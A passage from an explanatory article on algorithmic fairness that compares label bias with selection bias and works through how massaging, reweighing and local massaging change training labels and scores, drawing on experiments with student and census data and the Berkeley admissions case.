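Most positive women are strong candidates, so when positive women are missing from the data, the share of strong candidates among women falls, here from 50% in the population to 40% in the data. The fair model scores each kind of woman correctly but still shows a parity difference of 6 points, because weak candidates are overrepresented among the women in the data. To remove that difference, a model would have to score women too high or men too low.

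Favier and colleagues prove the general result with Jensen's inequality. For a curve that bends downwards, this says that the average of the curve's values is no higher than the curve's value at the average. The curve in question converts the share of positive labels in the data, r, into the fair probability, p. Solving the equation for the odds gives

p = r / (δ + (1 − δ) × r)

When δ is below 1, this curve bends downwards. For the women, r is 66.7% for 300 and 11.1% for 450, and averages 33.3%. Converting each value and then averaging gives the fair model's average score on the data, 44%. Averaging first and then converting gives the women's fair rate, 50%. The inequality means that the first figure can't exceed the second, and the two are equal only if every woman has the same probability. When δ is above 1, the curve bends upwards and the inequality reverses.

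The theorem states that the fair model's parity difference doesn't shrink to zero, however large the sample, under these conditions:

- The fair world has parity.
- A person's chance of being in the data depends only on their group and true label.
- Positive cases are no more likely than negative ones to be in the data in the deprived group, and no less likely in the favoured group.
- In at least one group, the two chances differ and the attributes carry some information about the label.

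If the third condition fails, the effects on the two groups may cancel out. If half of the positive men were missing too, the fair model's average score would be 44% for both groups. But Favier and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this. If the men's attributes also predicted their labels perfectly, the fair model would average 33% for men and 44% for women. Both groups would have the same share of positive labels in the data, so massaging would change nothing.

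A similar result holds for yes-or-no decisions. The share of a group that a classifier accepts is

share accepted = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

where the base rate is the share of the group that is positive, and the false positive rate is the share of negative cases that the classifier accepts. Losing positive women at random changes the women's base rate but neither of the other two rates. A classifier that accepts the strong candidates has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. It accepts half of each group in the population, but only 40% of the women in the data.

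Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that when groups' base rates differ between training and use, a classifier that does better than chance can't satisfy parity under both sets of base rates unless the changes in the two groups happen to offset each other. If selection has changed only the women's base rate, no such offset is possible. A classifier that has parity on the training data, and accepts deserving women more often than undeserving ones, must then accept women and men at different rates in the population.

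### What massaging does to the scores

In the example, the ranker puts strong women at the top of the promotion list and weak men at the top of the demotion list, so all 72 new positive labels go to strong women and all 72 removed ones come from weak men. The table assumes that the final classifier can tell men from women through proxies and learns each share exactly. All figures are percentages except those in the last column, which are percentage points.

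| Model | Strong women | Weak women | Strong men | Weak men | Average for women in the population | Average for men in the population | Parity difference in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 80.0 | 20.0 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 6.0 |
| Untreated | 66.7 | 11.1 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 38.9 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| Massaged | 90.7 | 11.1 | 80.0 | 5.6 | 50.9 | 42.8 | −0.1 |
| Reweighed | 75.0 | 15.8 | 75.0 | 15.8 | 45.4 | 45.4 | 5.9 |

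In the population, the untreated model puts men 11.1 points ahead, but massaging overshoots and puts women 8.1 points ahead. Reweighing gives both groups the same average.

The last column shows how an ordinary test could lead an engineer to choose the wrong model. If the test data are missing the same people as the training data, the massaged model appears to have almost perfect parity, while the reweighed model appears to favour men by 5.9 points. Legast and colleagues confirmed experimentally that selection bias in the test data distorts the measured parity difference, whereas label bias leaves it unchanged.

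The harm from the distorted scores depends on how people use them. With a cut-off of 50%, all four models accept the strong candidates and reject the weak ones, so the choice of method makes no difference. But if an organisation fills 500 places from the highest score down, the untreated model gives them all to men and the massaged model gives them all to women. The reweighed model, like the fair one, has all 1,000 strong candidates tied for the 500 places. The distortion also matters when the score itself has consequences, for example when a bank uses it to set an interest rate.

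The damage also depends on how well the attributes predict the label. The next table repeats the calculation with different probabilities for strong and weak candidates, and gives the men's average score in the population minus the women's.

| Fair probability for strong and weak candidates (%) | Untreated (points) | Massaged (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 16.7 | −0.1 |
| 60 and 40 | 16.1 | −1.4 |
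| 80 and 20 | 11.1 | −8.1 |
| 100 and 0 | 0.0 | −14.4 |

Massaging works well on this measure when the attributes are weak predictors of the label. In the second row it also improves the decisions. The untreated model gives strong women a score of 43%, so a cut-off of 50% rejects them, while the massaged model gives them 63%, which is enough to accept them. In the last row, every strong woman in the data is positive and every weak woman is negative. The untreated model is therefore right about everyone, and the 144 false labels only introduce errors. So massaging does the most harm in datasets with highly predictive attributes, which engineers would usually consider the best.

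Without proxies for sex, a classifier in the main example would have to give men and women with the same qualifications the same score. Both groups would then have the same average score in the population, with or without massaging. Massaging would only make the scores more extreme, changing them from 75% and 16% to 84% and 8%.

### Why reweighing reverses this kind of selection

Reweighing gives each person a weight that depends on their group and label. The formula from Kamiran and Calders is

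weight = (people in the group × people with the label) / (all people × people in the group with the label)

Each person's weight is the number of people who would have their combination of group and label if the two were independent, divided by the number who actually have it. In the example, each positive woman has a weight of 750 × 750 / (1,750 × 250) ≈ 1.29. The weight is 0.86 for negative women and positive men, and 1.14 for negative men.

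Within a group, these weights multiply everyone's odds by the weight of a positive case divided by the weight of a negative one. That simplifies to

factor = overall odds in the data / the group's odds in the data

Selection has multiplied both the group's odds and the odds for each set of attributes by δ. When the factor is applied, δ cancels out:

reweighed odds = fair odds × overall odds in the data / the group's fair odds

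If the fair world has parity, both groups have the same fair odds, so the remaining error is the same for everybody. The data in the example contain 750 positive and 1,000 negative cases, so the overall odds are 0.75, while each group's fair odds are 1. Everyone's odds are therefore three quarters of what they should be. Strong candidates have odds of 3 instead of 4, or a score of 75% instead of 80%. Reweighing removed the difference between the groups but kept the data's overall base rate, which is too low because positive women are missing.

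The derivation depends on parity in the fair world, but it doesn't require an estimate of how many people are missing. Favier and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses reweighing implicitly assumes a specific form of selection bias.

Blum and Stangl suggest a different correction for cases where only positive members of the disadvantaged group are missing. It gives each such member in the data a weight of 1/β, where β is the share of them who were included, and leaves every other weight at 1. In the example, each positive woman would count twice, which would restore the correct scores and base rate. One can infer β by comparing the two groups' odds, but only if one already knows that the data has this fault. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that such a correction depends on the exact form of the bias.

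Both methods are special cases of weighting people to make up for others who are missing. When the chance of being in the data varies from person to person, the usual weight is one divided by that chance. *Don't Throw it Away!* warns that this can make learning unstable when the chance is small, because a few people then have very large weights.

### Signs that tell the two biases apart

The women's share of positive labels would also be 33.3% if nobody were missing and a third of the deserved positive labels had been changed to negative, but the data would differ in other ways.

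| | Half of the positive women are missing | A third of women's positive labels are lost |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the data | 750 | 1,000 |
| Strong candidates among the women (%) | 40 | 50 |
| Strong women with a positive label (%) | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Weak women with a positive label (%) | 11.1 | 13.3 |
| AUC among the women | 0.80 | 0.725 |
| Women with a wrong label | 0 | 167 |

One sign is how often the strongest candidates have a positive label. Losing a third of deserved labels at random would leave at most two thirds of them with one. But selection has little effect on people whose outcome is almost certain, since halving the odds only lowers a probability of 99% to 98%. If nearly all of the strongest women in the data have a positive label, a constant rate of lost labels can't explain the gap.

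If men and women with the same attributes are equally likely to deserve a positive label, the two biases also leave different patterns in the data. Favier and colleagues show that, across kinds of candidate, label bias makes the women's share of positive labels vary with the men's along a straight line, while selection bias keeps the ratio between their odds constant. In the selection example, the women's odds are half the men's for both strong and weak candidates. The comparison needs at least three kinds of candidate, because a straight line fits any two points.

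The AUC is useful because random errors in the labels make positive and negative cases harder to separate. Asiaee and Aryan prove that each group's AUC stays the same when only its base rate changes, so selection that depends on the label alone leaves it at 0.80, whereas lost labels reduce it to 0.725. Ceccon and colleagues' measure combines two comparisons. The first compares the AUC within each group, and the second compares how well a model separates one group's positive cases from the other group's negative cases. When they added label bias to real datasets, the measure rose on nearly all of them, although the rise was barely noticeable on a dataset about reoffending. It stayed fairly stable when they removed members of the disadvantaged group at random.

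None of these signs is conclusive. Women's outcomes could be harder to predict because the recorded attributes describe women's work less well. Ceccon and colleagues don't say how large a difference has to be to be suspicious, and they concede that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ. Some label bias also produces the same pattern as selection. In Jiang and Nachum's model, a labeller who is biased but still tries to be accurate multiplies everyone's odds of a positive label by the same factor, so each kind of person gets exactly the share of positive labels that selection would produce.

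Selection bias is also impossible to rule out from the data alone. Favier and colleagues prove that any dataset could have come from a fair world with parity through some pattern of selection, so one can only ask whether the required pattern is believable. In their invented data on degrees, where 71% of men and 27% of women have a positive label, δ would have to be 6.75 times as high for men as for women. In the census income data, the ratio would be about 3.6. If the men were sampled fairly, a high-earning woman would have to be only 28% as likely to be in the data as a low-earning one, which is hard to believe of a census.

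### Outside data that would settle the question

Comparing the data with population figures can show whether the sample is representative. Label bias doesn't change anyone's attributes, so under label bias alone the women in the data should resemble the women in the population. Under selection, 40% of the women in the data are strong candidates, compared with 50% in the population. This comparison doesn't require labels for the population, so a list of everyone eligible or everyone who applied may be enough. The total number of women is less informative, because women who are missing at random don't distort the odds. A mismatch in attributes doesn't prove this kind of selection, since people might be missing because of their attributes alone.

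Unlabelled population data can also provide an estimate of the true base rate. Asiaee and Aryan use two established methods for this, one of which has a simple form when there are two outcomes. Rearranging the formula for the share accepted gives

base rate = (share accepted − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

One can estimate a group's base rate in the population from a classifier's true and false positive rates, measured on the labelled data, and the share of the group it accepts in the population. In the selection example, the classifier accepts half of all women in the population, so their base rate is (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 50%, compared with 33.3% in the data. If the labels were wrong instead, the women's false positive rate measured against them would be 35%, and the formula would return the recorded share, 33.3%. With the right base rates, one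 can correct a model's scores by multiplying each group's odds by a constant. This would also correct the base rate that reweighing leaves wrong.

An independent figure for the share of women who deserve a positive label can show that the data are biased, but not which bias is present. If that figure is 50% and the recorded share is 33.3%, either explanation could account for the gap.

The most direct way to test for label bias is to audit the labels. An organisation can apply the blind assessment used for checking a ranker to a random sample of women with negative labels. If a third of the positive labels women deserved were lost, 167 of the 667 negative labels would be wrong, so an audit of 60 files would find about 15 errors. Under pure selection bias, it would find none apart from the assessors' own mistakes. The assessors need evidence unaffected by the original bias, such as later performance,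 or they may repeat the same errors.

Software can suggest further files to examine. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) describes a method that estimates how much each training example contributes to a model's mistakes on test cases. Examples with a large average influence may have wrong labels. But if the test labels have the same bias, some of the apparent mistakes will be correct predictions. The selected files aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate the overall error rate.

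Both kinds of evidence are worth collecting even when the parity difference is zero, because the two biases can hide each other. An example from Blum and Stangl can be worked through with 400 women, of whom 100 deserve a positive label. Two thirds of the 300 undeserving women are missing from the data, and half of the deserving women are labelled negative by mistake. The data then contain 200 women, 50 of them with a positive label, which matches the correct rate of a quarter. If a quarter of the men also have a positive label, neither massaging nor reweighing changes anything. But half of the deserving women still have the wrong label, so a learning algorithm that minimises errors has no reason to prefer accepting the deserving women to rejecting every woman. An audit would find that 50 of the 150 negative labels were wrong, and a comparison with the population would show that deserving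 women were twice as common in the data as they should be.

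## What tests against fair labels show

The calculations for label bias and selection bias used invented people, so each person's fair label was known. Researchers have also run experiments in which they trained classifiers on biased data and tested them on labels they had reason to consider fair. Massaging does worse in these experiments than in ordinary ones.

### Why a biased test misleads

Biased test labels make a classifier that repeats unfair rejections look more accurate than one that corrects them. They also distort fairness measures that rely on labels. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women deserve a positive label, but 20 of the deserving women have a negative one. A classifier that is right about all 200 people accepts 20 of the 70 women with a negative label and none of the 50 men with one, so it looks biased in favour of women. A classifier that repeats all 20 mistakes seems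 to treat the groups equally.

Legast and colleagues measured these distortions by scoring the same models on a biased and an unbiased version of each test set. Label bias distorted accuracy and equalised odds, which requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in both groups. Selection bias distorted all five of their measures, but generally less than label bias did.

### Adding bias to data with little disparity

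A fair test needs two versions of the same data, a biased one for training and a fair one for testing. Researchers can simulate both, but Lenders warns in her doctoral thesis, *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (2024), that developers tend to build their own assumptions about discrimination into simulated data, which makes their methods look better than they are. Legast and colleagues instead took real data in which men and women had similar results, treated the recorded labels as fair, and added bias of a known type and strength. They trained models on the biased version and tested them on the original.

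| Dataset | Students | Men or boys (%) | Pass rate (%) | Male minus female pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology course | 7,040 | 81.7 | 48.2 | −2.5 |
| Social science course | 7,632 | 11.6 | 48.7 | −2.6 |
| School students | 649 | 40.9 | 84.6 | −5.7 |
| School students, balanced | 532 | 50.0 | 81.2 | 0.0 |

The two courses are the Open University ones described earlier, from the OULAD dataset, and the school students come from Student, a dataset about a Portuguese course. To make the balanced version, Legast and colleagues randomly removed girls who had passed until both sexes had the same number of students and passes. They used only this version of the school data to compare methods for correcting bias, because the gap in the full version was too large for their assumption of equal groups.

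A small gap doesn't prove that every label is right, since errors can cancel out. Legast and colleagues accept this but argue that the experiment still shows whether a method can recover a given set of labels from a distorted copy.

They created label bias as described earlier, by subtracting a penalty from the scores of all the men or boys and adding a little random noise to everyone's. At the highest level, the penalty equals half the range of scores. If grades run from 0 to 20, a level of 0.3 takes three points off every boy's grade, so a boy needs 13 to pass instead of 10. The Open University data have only four results (withdrawn, fail, pass and distinction), which they converted to scores. All men with an ordinary pass therefore start from the same score, and only the noise determines which of them fail. Such errors should suit massaging, because they barely change how the men rank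 against each other.

They modelled selection bias in two main ways. In self-selection, men with low scores are more likely to be missing. In malicious selection, a share of the men who passed and the same share of the women who failed are missing, as if someone had picked the records to make men look worse. (They also tried removing men at random, which had a negligible effect.)

Legast and colleagues trained neural networks, decision trees and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Their main results are for random forests, the most accurate and stable of the three. They used ten folds for label bias and five for selection bias, and repeated this at ten levels of bias. They compared untreated models with eight correction methods, including massaging. They expected massaging to help against label bias but not to recover the fair data after selection bias.

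### Results under label bias

On the science course, massaging did well on the biased test data in accuracy and equalised odds. On the fair test data, Legast and colleagues found "a great loss of accuracy". The two methods that did best on the fair data both reverse uncertain predictions after training. They did poorly on the biased data, so an engineer with only that test set would have chosen massaging over either of them.

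Legast and colleagues judge massaging more favourably when they discuss all the datasets together, saying that its effect under label bias was positive overall. It considerably reduced the parity difference and the gap in equalised odds in every case but one. They treat that case as an outlier: on the balanced school data with no added bias, the models in three folds gave every boy a positive prediction. Massaging's effect on accuracy was "moderate at best" and slightly negative in a few cases. Measures of fairness between individuals mostly improved, but this depended on the dataset and the level of bias.

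These two verdicts probably come from different comparisons. An untreated model trained on heavily biased labels also loses a lot of accuracy, so a massaged model can be slightly better than the untreated one and still be much worse than a model trained on fair labels. If so, massaging did help under label bias, but it did much more to make the groups' results equal than to make the decisions correct.

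### Could the size of the groups explain the loss?

The penalty applied only to men, who are 82% of the students in the science course and 12% in the social science course. The arithmetic of the swap suggests that this difference matters a great deal, but this is an inference, not a result that Legast and colleagues report.

As shown earlier, when the only errors are positive labels that the deprived group lost, massaging leaves the total number of wrong labels unchanged, even with a perfect ranker. The same formula implies that massaging can restore at most a fraction of the lost labels equal to the favoured group's share of the data. That share is 18% in the science course, where women are the favoured group.

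The next table covers a hypothetical case in which men and women deserve to pass equally often, but half of the men's passes are wrongly changed to fails. All other labels are right. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Fair pass rate | Men's recorded pass rate | Both groups' pass rate after massaging | Lost passes restored by a perfect ranker | Labels still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
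| Science and technology course | 48.2 | 24.1 | 28.5 | 18 | 19.7 |
| Social science course | 48.7 | 24.4 | 45.9 | 88 | 2.8 |
| School students, balanced | 81.2 | 40.6 | 60.9 | 50 | 20.3 |

In the science course, a classifier that matched the massaged pass rate would pass 28.5% of students, although 48.2% deserve to pass. At least 19.7% of its decisions would be wrong, however well it ranked the students. A classifier trained on the original labels that matched the recorded pass rate would have the same minimum error rate, because massaging doesn't change the total number of passes. In the social science course, the minimum is only 2.8%.

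Some published results fit this explanation. Legast and colleagues found that label bias had a minimal effect on overall measures for untreated models in the social science course, which they attribute to the small share of men. They also expect group size to matter less if the favoured group receives a bonus as well. This agrees with the arithmetic, because massaging would then have undeserved passes to reverse. The method that did best at moderate and high levels of label bias accepts uncertain cases among men and rejects them among women. It doesn't have to keep the total number of passes fixed, so it can raise that number where most students are men.

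But the two courses also differ in subject and students, and Legast and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets differ in several ways at once. A better test would draw three equally large samples from one course, with 20%, 50% and 80% men, and add the same penalty to each. If the explanation is right, massaging should restore less of the men's pass rate as their share grows. Group size can't be the full explanation, though. In the balanced school data, a one-sided penalty would also leave a fifth of the labels wrong, mostly because so many students deserve to pass.

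### Results under selection bias

Selection bias often left massaging little to correct. With 17 attributes and data on thousands of students, Legast and colleagues' untreated models still learned who was likely to pass, except when malicious selection was extreme. When the researchers kept only the nine least informative attributes, the models relied more on sex and became less fair.

After malicious selection in the science course, massaging made results on the fair test data worse, producing a bias against women that grew with the level of selection. On the biased test data, however, it appeared to improve parity. Two other methods, reweighing and training without the sensitive attribute, improved both accuracy and parity on the fair data, but on the biased data they seemed to lower accuracy without improving parity. Massaging did much less harm in the balanced school data.

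The number of labels that massaging changes may explain this contrast. Suppose half of the men who passed and half of the women who failed are missing from the science course. About 32% of the remaining men and 65% of the remaining women passed, and every label is true. To reach parity, massaging would change about 260 of the women's 620 passes to fails, or 42%. With the same selection in the balanced school data, it would change about 20 of the girls' 216 passes, or 9%.

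Self-selection caused an even stronger bias against women on every dataset. The men who remained were better than average, so men were already ahead in the training data, and giving them more positive labels could only widen the gap. Legast and colleagues point out that massaging changes labels in only one direction. Their version kept promoting men even though women now had the lower pass rate.

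The result therefore depends partly on implementation. If the deprived group had been defined as the one with the lower share of positive labels in the training data, massaging would have promoted women instead. The training labels would then have reached parity, but the swap would still have falsified true labels, this time at the expense of men. When software asks the user to name the deprived group, it is worth checking the sign of the parity difference before running it.

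In their summary table, Legast and colleagues rate massaging's effect as positive under label bias, but they report that it introduces significant unfairness under both types of selection bias. They rate reweighing's effect as positive under all three types of bias, and its results under selection bias come close to those of a model trained on fair data.

The same researchers had used this design in an earlier workshop paper, *Influence of Label and Selection Bias on Fairness Interventions* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2025), to test massaging, reweighing and training without the sensitive attribute. There too, they concluded that a dataset's characteristics affect how well a method works. The later paper adds five methods that act after training, but it is not an independent replication because it comes from the same team.

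### Labels biased by people

Real prejudice is less regular than a penalty chosen by researchers, so Daphne Lenders and Toon Calders collected biased labels from people for *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023). They used records of Portuguese school students, whose actual exam results served as the fair labels. In an online experiment, each participant read eight short student profiles, which gave a name that indicated the student's sex and details such as study time and alcohol consumption. Participants then ranked the students by how well they expected them to do and predicted their grades.

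According to Lenders, the researchers encouraged stereotypes by first showing some participants examples of two boys with low grades and a girl with a high one. Others saw a graph suggesting that problems such as absences hurt boys' chances more than girls', and a third group saw neither. To create the biased labels, Lenders and Calders labelled the bottom two students in each ranking as failing and the top two as passing. The other students kept their real results.

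| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 428 | 428 |
| Passed the exam | 361 | 346 |
| Have a pass in the biased labels | 324 | 248 |
| Passed, but have a biased label of fail | 54 | 105 |
| Failed, but have a biased label of pass | 17 | 7 |

The real pass rates differ by only 3.5 points, but the biased rates differ by almost 18. People of both sexes have wrong labels in both directions, which is more realistic than a penalty on only one group.

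Lenders and Calders trained models on the biased labels, with and without massaging, using ten-fold cross-validation and three types of classifier: logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network. When the models were tested against the fair labels, massaging reduced the gap between boys and girls but lowered accuracy compared with no treatment. When tested against the biased labels, the same models seemed to combine a small gap with good accuracy. Lenders calls this "window dressing", because the shares of passes become more equal without any guarantee that the right students get them. Exponentiated gradient reduction, another method of making predictions more equal, had the same fault. Situation testing, which looks for people who are treated worse in the data than similar members of the other group, was more promising, especially with logistic regression.

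The counts in the table suggest that massaging lowered accuracy by demoting girls who had really passed. Applied to the whole dataset, it would promote 38 boys to a pass and demote 38 girls to a fail. If it chose them at random, about 58% of the promotions would be correct, because 105 of the 180 boys labelled as failing had really passed. But about 95% of the demotions would be wrong, because only 17 of the 324 girls labelled as passing had really failed. The number of wrong labels would rise from 183 to about 211. A perfect ranker would reduce it to 149, but a ranker trained on the biased labels is unlikely to come close.

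Stereotypes made the ranker's task harder. Among boys who studied for less than two hours, 66 of 184 (36%) had passed but had a biased label of fail, compared with 39 of 244 (16%) among all other boys. A ranker trained on the biased labels will probably associate short study times with failing and place the first group low on the promotion list, even though its labels were more often wrong.

The dataset is small, and Lenders warns against generalising from it. The exam results are fair only in the sense that every student had the chance to take the exam. They don't correct for unequal chances to prepare, for example because only some families could afford a tutor.

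### Massaging as a baseline in ProbLog4Fairness

Adriaensen and colleagues used the same student data to test ProbLog4Fairness, a method in which the user describes how the bias arose and the program takes that description into account during training. They trained neural networks and repeated five-fold cross-validation with ten random seeds. Against the fair labels, massaging had a lower F1 score than their method. (The F1 score combines the share of predicted passes that are correct with the share of real passes that the model finds.)

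Massaging generally reached parity on the simulated datasets of 10,000 people, but its accuracy on the unbiased labels was limited. The result was similar when the bias was in people's recorded attributes rather than their labels. Half of the simulated people belonged to the disadvantaged group, so massaging can lose accuracy even when neither group is small.

The comparison gives ProbLog4Fairness an advantage because Adriaensen and colleagues supplied it with the correct error rates. In the student data, they estimated those rates from the fair labels, while massaging used only the biased ones. The experiments therefore show what massaging misses more clearly than how much an organisation would gain by switching. Adriaensen and colleagues calculate that an organisation would need fair labels for about 184 people in the relevant group to estimate one error rate to within 10 percentage points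 with 95% confidence. Here, the relevant group is members of the disadvantaged group who deserve a positive label.

### Does fairness always cost accuracy?

A fairness requirement can't raise the best achievable accuracy when accuracy is measured against one fixed set of labels, because the unrestricted search already includes every classifier that meets the requirement. This argument supports a belief many researchers have held, that making a classifier fairer must make it less accurate. The argument doesn't apply when a classifier is trained on biased labels and its accuracy is measured against fair ones.

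Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested that case with data based on COMPAS, which contains records about defendants in a Florida county. They simulated fair labels that were independent of the protected attribute, then made some of them wrong, with a bias parameter of 0.25. They trained a series of classifiers that differed only in how strongly they enforced parity. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the fair ones. They did not test massaging, so the result is evidence about the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy, not about massaging itself.

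Favier and colleagues later developed a theory that explains this reversal. Legast and colleagues found it in real student data, where several methods improved both accuracy and fairness. They argue that looking for the best trade-off between the two on biased data can harm both.

All these experiments start from a fair world in which the groups have equal or nearly equal shares of positive labels. A perfect classifier would then have little or no parity difference, so accuracy and fairness can rise together. Wick and colleagues recognise that the argument may seem to assume its conclusion. They answer that a classifier can satisfy parity by deciding at random, so greater fairness does not guarantee greater accuracy. They also say that enforcing parity could reduce accuracy if the groups really differ, and that practitioners have to judge which assumption fits their case.

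Fairer predictions are therefore not always less accurate. In Lenders and Calders's experiment, however, massaging made the predictions more equal but less accurate, even when they were tested against fair labels. A model trained on the fair labels did better on both measures, so the loss of accuracy came from the way massaging reached parity.

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), a large study of methods for tabular data, found that gains for one group came with corresponding losses for another. Massaging builds such an exchange into the training labels, because every promotion requires a demotion. Whether a particular loss is unfair depends on whether the person deserved the label, which can be checked only against fair labels.

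### Comparing two classifiers with few fair labels

An organisation rarely has fair labels for everyone in its test set, but it can compare the accuracy of a massaged classifier with that of an untreated one by reassessing only the people on whom they disagree. If both classifiers give a person the same decision, they are both right or both wrong, so that person doesn't affect the difference in accuracy.

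Suppose the two classifiers disagree about 120 of 2,000 test applicants. Assessors who see neither the predictions nor the recorded outcomes agree with the massaged classifier in 75 of these cases and with the untreated one in 45. The massaged classifier is more accurate by 30 cases in 2,000, or 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about half a point. Assessors don't need to review the other 1,880 files to measure this difference, but they would to measure the accuracy of each classifier.

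The count should be separate for each group, because a classifier may correct many decisions about women while making new mistakes about men. Even when every new label is right, the difference may be wrong if people are missing from the test and the remaining applicants don't represent those the classifier will judge.

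## When part of the difference between groups is justified

Massaging removes the whole parity difference, which assumes that none of it is justified. The experiments with fair labels could not test that assumption, because in their data both groups deserved nearly the same results. In other datasets, the groups differ in something that legitimately affects the outcome. Žliobaitė and colleagues point out that women in the census income data work 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4. They argue that a model giving both sexes the same income would pay men less than women for the same hours, which is reverse discrimination.

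### Two courses with fair admissions

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a university with two courses. Eighty of the men and 20 of the women choose engineering, and the rest choose medicine. Engineering admits 50% of its applicants and medicine admits 20%, regardless of sex.

| | Men, engineering | Women, engineering | Men, medicine | Women, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
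| Admitted | 40 | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Positive labels after massaging | 35 | 19 | 0 | 16 |

The university admits 44 men and 26 women. The parity difference of 18 points comes entirely from applicants' choice of course. Ordinary massaging would swap the labels of 9 pairs, changing 18 labels even though the admission decisions within each course were fair.

The last row is for a ranker whose only inputs are the applicants' course and sex. It puts the women rejected from engineering at the top of the promotion list and the men admitted to medicine at the top of the demotion list. In the altered data, engineering accepts 95% of women and 44% of men, and medicine accepts no men.

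These changes may widen the gap in the predictions. A final classifier that used only the course would learn scores of 50% for engineering and 20% for medicine from the original labels, but 54% and 16% from the changed ones. The difference between men's and women's average scores would grow from 18 points to 23.

### Splitting the difference

Žliobaitė and colleagues divide the parity difference into a part that another attribute explains and a part that it does not, which they call "bad discrimination". The explanatory attribute, here the course, sorts people into categories. Within each category, they estimate the rate of positive labels that would have been fair by averaging the two groups' rates:

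fair rate = (men's rate + women's rate) / 2

explained difference = sum over categories of (share of men in the category − share of women in the category) × fair rate

unexplained difference = parity difference − explained difference

In the example, the fair rates are 50% and 20%, so the explained difference is

(0.8 − 0.2) × 50 + (0.2 − 0.8) × 20 = 30 − 12 = 18 points

and nothing remains unexplained. Rearranging the formulas makes it easier to see what the unexplained part measures:

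unexplained difference = sum over categories of (average of the category's share of men and its share of women) × (men's rate − women's rate)

It is a weighted average of the gaps within the categories. For the massaged labels in the table, it is about 36 points in favour of women.

The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the autumn of 1973. The university admitted about 44.2% of 8,442 men and 34.6% of 4,321 women (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*). The statistician Peter Bickel and his colleagues found no significant difference between the sexes within departments, and concluded that women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. In the six largest departments combined, the admission rate was 14 percentage points higher for men. The formula gives an explained difference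 of about 18 points in favour of men and an unexplained difference of about 4 points in favour of women.

Most of those 4 points come from one department, which admitted 82% of its female applicants and 62% of its male ones. Two other departments admitted men slightly more often. Because the formula averages the gaps, discrimination against women in one department can cancel out discrimination against men in another, so the gap within each department needs checking as well as the total.

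### Local massaging, step by step

Local massaging aims to remove only the unexplained part. It works as follows.

1. Divide the training data into categories by the explanatory attribute.
2. Calculate the fair rate in each category.
3. Train a separate ranker on each category, and rank its men and women separately.
4. For each group in the category, multiply the group's size by the distance between its rate and the fair rate. This is the number of labels to change.
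5. Demote that many men and promote that many women, in the same order as in ordinary massaging.
6. Put the categories back together and train one final classifier on all of them.

In the two-course example, every rate already equals the fair rate, so local massaging changes nothing.

Now suppose engineering does discriminate, admitting 60% of men and 40% of women, while medicine stays as it was. The parity difference is 28 points, of which 18 are explained and 10 are not. In engineering, local massaging demotes 80 × 0.10 = 8 men and promotes 20 × 0.10 = 2 women.

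| | Men, engineering | Women, engineering | Men, medicine | Women, medicine | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 200 |
| Admitted | 48 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 76 |
| After local massaging | 40 | 10 | 4 | 16 | 70 |
| After ordinary massaging | 38 | 20 | 0 | 18 | 76 |

Local massaging changes 10 labels and leaves in place the 18-point difference that comes from the choice of course. Ordinary massaging changes 28 labels. It promotes every woman who was rejected from engineering and again demotes all the men in medicine.

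Because the promotions and demotions need not match, the total number of positive labels falls from 76 to 70. A university that must fill 76 places could use the ordinary swap within engineering instead. Exchanging 3 pairs would bring both sexes to about 56%.

Žliobaitė and colleagues decided against using each course's overall admission rate as the target because it can shift the bias from sex to course. In their example, medicine admits 25% of 200 men and 15% of 800 women, and computer science admits 45% of 800 men and 35% of 200 women. Averaging the male and female rates gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science, but the overall admission rates are 17% and 43%. Medicine's overall rate is lower than its average because most of its applicants are women, who are admitted at too low a rate. Using the overall rates would keep this penalty on medicine and leave a difference of 15.6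 points between men and women, compared with 12 points using the averages.

The average is right only if the bias helped men as much as it hurt women. Suppose the fair rate in engineering is 50%, but the course admits 50% of men and only 30% of women. The gap is again 20 points, so local massaging again demotes 8 men and promotes 2 women. But all 8 men deserved their places, and the bias had wrongly rejected 4 women. Even with a perfect ranker, massaging therefore raises the number of wrong labels from 4 to 10. The formula also exaggerates the bias. It gives an unexplained difference of 10 points, but treating the women fairly would have narrowed the overall gap by only 4.

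Anyone implementing the method should check the direction of relabelling in each category. The published pseudocode always demotes men and promotes women, and it uses the absolute distance from the fair rate. In the Berkeley department that admitted 82% of women and 62% of men, following it literally would raise the women's rate to 92% and lower the men's to 52%.

### How well it worked in experiments

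Žliobaitė and colleagues first simulated applications from 10,000 men and 10,000 women. Each applicant had a random test score from 1 to 100 and got in if the score was above 70 after adjustments. In one version, computer science applicants gained 10 points and medicine applicants lost 10, while men gained 5 and women lost 5. The researchers varied how strongly sex predicted the choice of programme. When nearly all the women chose computer science and nearly all the men chose medicine, about 35% of women and 25% of men got in, despite a 10-point bias against women. To equalise these rates, ordinary massaging would have given men still more positive labels.

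They then used two real datasets, the Dutch census data and a sample of 15,696 people from the US census income data. They treated each attribute other than sex in turn as the explanatory one, and measured the unexplained difference in the predictions of decision trees with ten-fold cross-validation.

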